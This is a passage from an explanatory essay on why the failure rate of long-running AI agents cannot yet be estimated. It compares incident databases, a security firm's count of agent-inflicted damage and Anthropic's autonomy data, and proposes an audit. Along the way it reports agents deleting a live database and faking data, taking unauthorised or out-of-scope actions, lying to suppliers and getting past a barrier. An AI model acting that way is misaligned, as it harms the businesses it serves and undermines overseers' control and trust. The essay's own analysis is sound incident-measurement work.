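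The law does little to fill the gap. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act go to authorities that have no mandate to publish them. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers and to events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires reports to be published. Developers therefore largely choose what outsiders learn about their agents, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside a company. For example, OpenAI's post on its long-running model describes several failures in detail but does not give the number of sessions.

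The cases that become public are not a representative sample. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. Researchers who set out to break agents add failures that might never have happened in ordinary use. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses how to insure AI agents, says that growing public interest leads to more reports, while each failure gets less coverage as agents become routine. It suggests that under-reporting is by far the larger effect, but does not measure it.

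### Three counts with different rules

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that depends on submitted reports and human editors. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), it held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, covering everything from chatbots to self-driving cars. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that an incident must be a specific event, have adequate evidence, and involve harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Benchmark failures and errors that nobody relied on are normally excluded, so the simulated shopkeeper that wrote to the FBI would not qualify.

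A near miss usually counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a built-in safeguard worked as designed, editors would normally leave the event out. This rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it omits attempts that safeguards blocked. For example, if Lemkin's agent had been able to reach only test data, its destructive command would probably have no entry. The number of recorded events can therefore fall even if agents try forbidden actions as often as before.

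The number of entries also differs from the number of failures. If a failure involves the same system as an earlier incident and has a similar cause and harm, editors may file it as a "variant" of that incident. A single entry can cover anything from one event to thousands. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Using software, they estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

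The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects a wider range of cases. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard need only have the potential to cause harm. About ten events a day count as incidents or hazards, although the same page also gives an average of 30. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The software adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that develops slowly may be counted twice.

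The two databases give different accounts of the Replit case. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page attaches five reports to one incident and states that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data and delayed its recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* includes an AI-generated explanation that refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin got his data back, so anyone using that explanation to judge severity would overstate the harm.

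The count most relevant to unattended agents comes from the security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records dating from September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did damage without an outside attacker. Their sources included both databases, so their count is not an independent check on either.

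The study's count of 188 incidents is best treated as approximate. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, and it does not explain the difference. It also lists three "separate" incidents, each with an agent that got stuck in a loop and ran up a $47,000 bill. These could be one story that changed as people retold it, though three identical bills are possible. Some of the evidence is complaints that users posted on GitHub. One of the study's examples, a leak of customer records from a Sears chatbot service, involved a publicly accessible database, and Atherton and McGregor's rules exclude leaks that conventional access controls would explain.

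Cyera also sells protection against the kind of incident it counts. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of its Agent Guardian product, and the web page for Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises "188 alarming cases". Its commercial interest gives the company a reason to include doubtful cases, though it doesn't make the cases false.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, and then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. If they are right, the rise may reflect more use rather than more dangerous agents. Growing press interest could also have contributed.

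### Do any of the denominators give a rate?

Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the uneventful runs in the same group of deployments. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy includes several possible denominators besides the length of unattended stretches. The company's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

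However, an intervention does not always mean that the agent failed. In a wider sample, 32% of interruptions were to give technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users had enough help to continue by themselves. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer of them, although the higher success rate supports the first explanation.

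About 8,000 of the roughly one million customer tool calls in Anthropic's sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The study did not count mistakes, so its data are compatible with a mistake in one of every 1,000 irreversible actions or in one of every ten. Claude classified the calls, and it could not always tell a real action from a simulated one.

Dividing Cyera's 188 cases by Anthropic's million tool calls would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the cases come from many companies' products over almost three years, while the tool calls are a sample of one company's traffic. Anthropic also can't link customers' calls into sessions, so its sample could not give a failure rate per deployment even if somebody found every mistake in it.

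Controlled tests do produce rates. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, 10 of 122 runs went out of scope, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. That rate applies only to those models working on that challenge with internet access. Mengesha and colleagues offer the sensible rule that analysts should decline to estimate a quantity if its plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The failure rate of long-running agents in ordinary deployments appears to be such a quantity.

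### Hidden failures or early faults?

People draw two different conclusions from the known cases. One is that they are a small fraction of the total, because many failures go unnoticed and companies have little reason to publicise those they notice. The known cases became public only because an owner posted about them, a journalist took an interest or a developer chose to publish. On this view, what happened at PocketOS has probably happened at other companies without anyone outside hearing about it.

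This argument assumes that the unreported failures are numerous and reasonably similar to the reported ones. The first assumption is well supported. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Halamish and Tokarev say, based on conversations with customers, that companies under-report leaked secrets and agents that exceed their permissions. The second assumption is weaker, because a company can hide an exposed password more easily than a two-day outage, so the hidden failures are probably milder on average.

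Nobody knows how many failures go unreported. If half do, Cyera's 188 cases would imply a total of 376, and if 99.9% do, they would imply 188,000. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies report fewer than 2% of incidents, but multiplying Cyera's count by 50 wouldn't give a sound estimate, because their study began with incidents that were already public and so doesn't show how many stayed secret. Even a total of 188,000 could mean a low failure rate, since in a billion sessions it would be fewer than two in every 10,000.

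The other conclusion is that the known cases come from faults in prototypes, which ordinary engineering will fix. Replit's agent worked on the same database as live users, and Claudius sold metal cubes without seeing what they had cost. Their developers corrected both faults. Vending-Bench agents once broke down within months, but they now run for a simulated year without getting worse. Many technologies fail often at first, so a collection of early failures would make agents look worse than they will be.

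For this to hold, engineers must fix the causes of failures, not only the particular failures they have seen. Other operators must adopt the fixes, and new models must not introduce new faults. The record is mixed. PocketOS had a separate staging environment nine months after Replit introduced separate databases, but a stray token made that separation ineffective. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers although earlier GPT models had not, and OpenAI's more persistent model got past a barrier that had stopped its predecessors. Use must also grow more slowly than the failure rate falls. If the rate per session drops to a tenth while the number of sessions grows twentyfold, the number of failures doubles.

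The two conclusions can both be true, since one is about how many failures there are now and the other is about how the rate will change. They are connected, though, because engineers mostly fix the faults they know about. Those fixes will also prevent hidden failures that have the same causes, but if the causes are different, agents could appear to improve while the hidden failures continue. The evidence makes substantial under-reporting very likely and shows that engineers can fix particular faults. It does not yet support an estimate of how many hidden failures there are for each known one, or the conclusion that the whole problem will go away.

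### The data that would decide

An audit would begin with a random sample of complete sessions from many operators, regardless of how the sessions ended. Reviewers would count every serious failure, including the blocked attempts that the AI Incident Database leaves out, and record each session's length, model, permissions and irreversible actions. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 40,000 sessions should contain about 40 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30% if the sessions were independent. The sample would need to be larger if it included copies of an agent doing similar work, because their failures would be related.

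The auditors could then check how many of the failures had become public. If they found 200 and only two had appeared in the press or a database, the visible share would be about 1%. That would provide a basis, so far missing, for estimating the total number of failures from the public ones. A visible share of 50% would be strong evidence against a large number of hidden failures.

Researchers could repeat the audit with each new generation of models and count failures with familiar causes separately from those with new causes. A fall in both would support the view that engineering is removing the problem. If failures with familiar causes became rarer while new kinds kept appearing at the same rate, engineers would only be fixing problems as they arose.

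Comparisons of this sort need care because longer sessions may also involve harder tasks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. If long sessions fail R times as often as short ones, the factor must raise both the chance of a long session and the chance of failure by at least

R + √(R(R − 1)).

For R = 2 this is about 3.4. If long sessions failed twice as often as short ones, task difficulty could explain the whole difference only if hard tasks made both long sessions and failures at least 3.4 times as likely.

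*Quantifying Automation Risk* also recommends working directly with the organisations that use AI, and points to aviation, where staff can report near misses in confidence. A similar system for agents would collect reports of blocked commands and reversed deletions, which companies now have little reason to mention. The size of the audit should not be an obstacle, since Anthropic has already analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions to see when Claude asked questions and when people interrupted it. But privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data, so an audit with human reviewers would need operators willing to share their logs.
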